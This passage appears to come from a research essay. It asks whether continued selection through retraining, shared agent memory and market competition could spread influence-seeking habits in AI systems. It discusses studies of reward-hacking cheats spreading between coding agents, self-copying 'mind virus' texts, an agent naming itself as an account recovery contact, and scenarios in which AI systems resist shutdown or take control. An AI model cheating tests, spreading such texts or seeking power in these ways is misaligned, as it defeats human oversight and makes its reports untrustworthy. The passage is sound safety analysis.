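None of these experiments both changes a model's beliefs and offers it an unfamiliar way to gain influence. A tester could do both by training two copies of the server agent on documents based on the two release notes about recovery contacts. In one copy's documents, recovery contacts would gain the power to reset accounts, and in the other's they would lose it. No document would describe anyone volunteering for the duty or mention whether graders approve.

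If the copy that read that the duty comes with this power volunteered much more often, the tester would still have to find out why the power mattered to it. Reward might have strengthened an aim that favors power, or the agent might have taken the aim from a character it had read about. Making the power useless for the agent's task wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because an ambitious character would want the power anyway. To tell them apart, the tester could train more copies on text in which capable AIs turn down power they don't need. If the interest in the duty came from a character, this training should reduce it, even for duties the new text never mentioned. An aim that reward had built up over long training might be harder to change this way.

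## Can continued selection find new openings without any system foreseeing them?

The objection concerns a trained system that meets an opening for the first time. But developers retrain models after release, agents leave notes for other agents, and customers keep the products that work. If selection continues in these ways, a new opening can later become part of a system's training. Selection could then find openings that no single copy recognises when they appear, given enough copies, enough time and some way of keeping what works.

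### From a lucky accident to a habit

Suppose the server agent has no habit that fits the form for choosing a recovery contact, and it doesn't work out what the role allows. But one copy names itself as the contact by mistake. Its later tasks go faster because it can always restore its own access, so its scores rise. The developers retrain the agent on its best work, or the copy leaves a note about the form in a shared file, and other copies start to name themselves too, even though no copy or developer predicted that the role would bring control.

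The chain breaks if no copy makes the mistake, if the benefit comes too late for the training to connect it with the form, or if the opening has gone by the time the habit spreads. Suppose a copy takes the opening by chance once in a million episodes, and all the copies together run 100,000 episodes a day. The first success then comes after ten days on average. If the opening lasts $T$ days, the probability that some copy takes it is

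$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000\,T} \approx 1-e^{-T/10}$$

| How long the opening lasts | Chance of one in a million per episode | Chance of one in a billion per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 7 days | 50% | 0.07% |
| 30 days | 95% | 0.3% |
| 1 year | almost 100% | 3.6% |

Adding copies raises the chance of finding an opening as much as adding time does. At 10 million episodes a day across all copies, some copy would almost certainly take the one-in-a-million opening on the first day.

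An opening might have a one-in-a-billion chance because it requires three unusual steps in the same episode, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The first success would take about 27 years on average. But if each step gave an advantage by itself, selection could make one step common before any copy tried the next, and each new step would turn up after about 15 minutes. Continued selection is therefore much better at finding routes on which every step helps than routes that begin with a disadvantage.

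Forming a habit also takes more than one success. If retraining after each success doubled the probability of taking the opening, the expected waits would be 10 days, 5 days, 2.5 days and so on, which add up to 20 days. If each success raised the probability by only 10%, the total would be 110 days. Both figures assume that nothing else in the retraining weakens the habit. If the opening lasts one day and never recurs, a copy may still take it, but what it learned will have no later use.

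### Retraining and shared memory

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a behaviour that spread through people and training data. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes presented itself as Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that could be manipulative or hostile. Users posted these conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting, and companies usually modify their public models to prevent this. Sydney could spread this way without planning to, because people found it interesting.

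Selection could work faster through shared memory. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen imagines a memory store that every running copy of an AI can read and write to. The notes affect what the copies do, so predicting their behaviour requires knowing which notes survive and spread, as well as which actions earned reward. The simple causal graph of training leaves out this selection among notes. Mallen thinks that such cultural selection helps explain the "MechaHitler" persona of the chatbot Grok, but calls current discussion of the subject quite speculative. Some people worry that cultural selection would favour schemers, because systems with long-term goals have the most reason to shape later copies' motivations. But a note can also spread just because it is useful or easy to copy.

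Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied texts that spread between agents. In one set-up, two agents exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Any agent that had adopted the text then met a new agent. Some texts kept spreading just as well over ten meetings even though their original message had faded. Others kept their message by including instructions to copy them word for word. Such a text is a good example of an influence-seeking pattern with no goals of its own.

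However, a language model wrote the new versions of these texts knowing that the aim was a belief that would spread, so the search was not blind. The agents that passed the texts on also understood the instructions. A short warning in an agent's own instructions made it almost immune, and the researchers found no case of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

### When does a copied habit grow?

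Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a cheat should spread from one group of programming agents to the next. Each agent sees $k$ earlier solutions that passed the tests. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes the tests when it has seen none. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing solutions is multiplied at each step by about

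$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Suppose each agent sees five solutions and has a 5% chance of copying a single cheat. If agents can solve half of the problems honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.5 and the cheat dies out. If they can solve only a tenth, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2.5 and the cheat spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

The experiments began with models that had read documents about the testing software and then learned to cheat through reward training. Their cheats spread to some models from other companies through code, written plans and shared memory. On hard problems, some chains of agents kept cheating after the original cheating agent had left, and in one case the comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive. Several models that assigned tasks also gave more work to the cheating agent than to a version of it that had not learned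 to cheat. The agent thus gained influence by cheating, although its training had rewarded only passing tests.

The formula assumes that agents never cheat unless they have seen cheating. It therefore describes how cheating spreads once it exists and doesn't cover how likely an agent is to discover it.

### Do agents discover cheats or copy them?

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents were told not to write special code for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code anyway, for example to return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

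Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted each entry. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

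The effect also carried over to new problems, but mostly within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the second problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes preserved little of the difference.

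Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, along with honest agents that either stayed silent or warned the others. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% did so three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from the honest agents kept the figure three rounds later to 12% instead of 30%. One persistent cheat doesn't always lead others to cheat, since none of 3,055 agents did so on a second problem.

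These experiments are much better evidence of copying than of discovery, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Some agents cheated without an example. In the teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, whereas team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. In another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, so seeing others fail can be enough to prompt some agents to try something else.

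But this is only a weak form of discovery. The instructions had already mentioned the trick in order to forbid it, and the models had presumably read about it many times. An accepted cheat gave them an example to copy and evidence that the system would tolerate it. By contrast, nobody had told the server agent what a recovery contact could do. The models' parameters also stayed fixed, and Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that entered a shared memory or a training set would have a lasting effect.

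Evidence from outside the laboratory has a similar problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they learned there.

If an opening lasts a day and one copy finds it in the morning, a shared record could let thousands of other copies use it by the afternoon without retraining. This doesn't raise the chance that at least one copy finds it that day, which is still only 9.5%, as in the earlier calculation.

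### Slow loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seeking power. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve people. A company that requires human approval for every decision becomes slower than its rivals, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressures to be replaced by those who don't. Companies that delegate decisions to AI can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more delegation.

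The openings in this story are familiar. A manager asks whether the server agent could handle one more task, and thousands of other managers ask the same question every week. People create these openings on purpose, so no copy has to find one by accident. The managers foresee the savings, even if nobody foresees the combined effect.

Selection between companies could then spread heavy delegation. If companies that delegate heavily start with a tenth of the market, and their sales grow by 20% a year relative to those of other companies, they would have nine-tenths of the market after about 24 years, even if no company imitated another. They need not serve people better in every respect to grow this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI that outcompete purely human labour because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well.

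Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out protest, political conflict and other ways people might slow or reverse the process. The objection is especially strong here because people have 24 years to notice an opening that recurs for that long. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that noticing may not be enough, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and a country that holds back may fall behind others. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the process would be smooth, but they have little to do with whether habits extend to new situations.

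It is also debatable how much the slow story involves influence-seeking by AI. The server agent may gain influence only by being useful, while managers and markets do the selecting. Being useful counts as an influence-seeking pattern in the broad sense, because it tends to bring the agent more work. But someone could accept the whole story and still believe the agent would miss every new opening nobody handed it.

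*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single agent could bring about the same end state without any competition, because doing so is its best strategy. In that state, people keep formal authority but can't use it. People who saw their influence shrinking therefore couldn't conclude that no AI was trying to reduce it.

### Sudden loss of control

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a sudden failure in which influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. That point would probably come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. The systems then stop cooperating, because they have more to gain from controlling what is left after the catastrophe than from pleasing people.

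Continued selection is a poor explanation for a system changing its behaviour at a decisive moment. That moment happens only once, so no copy can learn from an earlier success, and until then selection favours the opposite behaviour. To change at the right time, the system must either recognise that its situation has changed, which takes foresight, or have a habit that happens to suit the new situation.

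During a serious cyberattack, frightened administrators might give emergency access to any system that could help. An agent with a habit of accepting whatever widens its access would gain a lot of it without understanding the crisis, because offers of access would be familiar even if the crisis was new. Such a habit would also be more dangerous than a series of accidents. If five unrelated systems each had a 9.5% chance of a lucky action on the same day, the chance that all five would act is about eight in a million. Thousands of copies of one model share the same habits, so a habit that happens to work for one copy may work for all of them.

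One objection is that selection may have earlier cases to build on. Christiano expects smaller failures before a large one, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. Selection could build on any attempts that succeeded, but people would also learn from these failures and remove the systems they caught. The surviving behaviour would mostly be what people had missed or failed to understand. Christiano also warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may get no medium-sized warnings before the large one.

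Another objection is that the catastrophe may not require foresight. In Christiano's description, a few automated systems fail after a local shock, their failures disturb other systems, and more and more of them end up in situations far from their training. Habits that stop working could cause all of this, but a system that fails doesn't necessarily gain influence. Christiano distinguishes this catastrophe from an ordinary accident because it leaves people facing influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove. Habits without goals can more easily explain the breakdown than how those systems would keep power when people try to take it back.

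Christiano also describes a version with no visible catastrophe, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' account. Military leaders issue an order one day and find that the automated systems ignore it. The leaders could have lost control gradually, through years of ordinary delegation, and only the discovery would be sudden. Until then, the systems would need no more foresight than those Kulveit and colleagues describe. Afterward, the systems would have to withstand a determined attempt to regain control, and ordinary delegation would have given them little practice at that.
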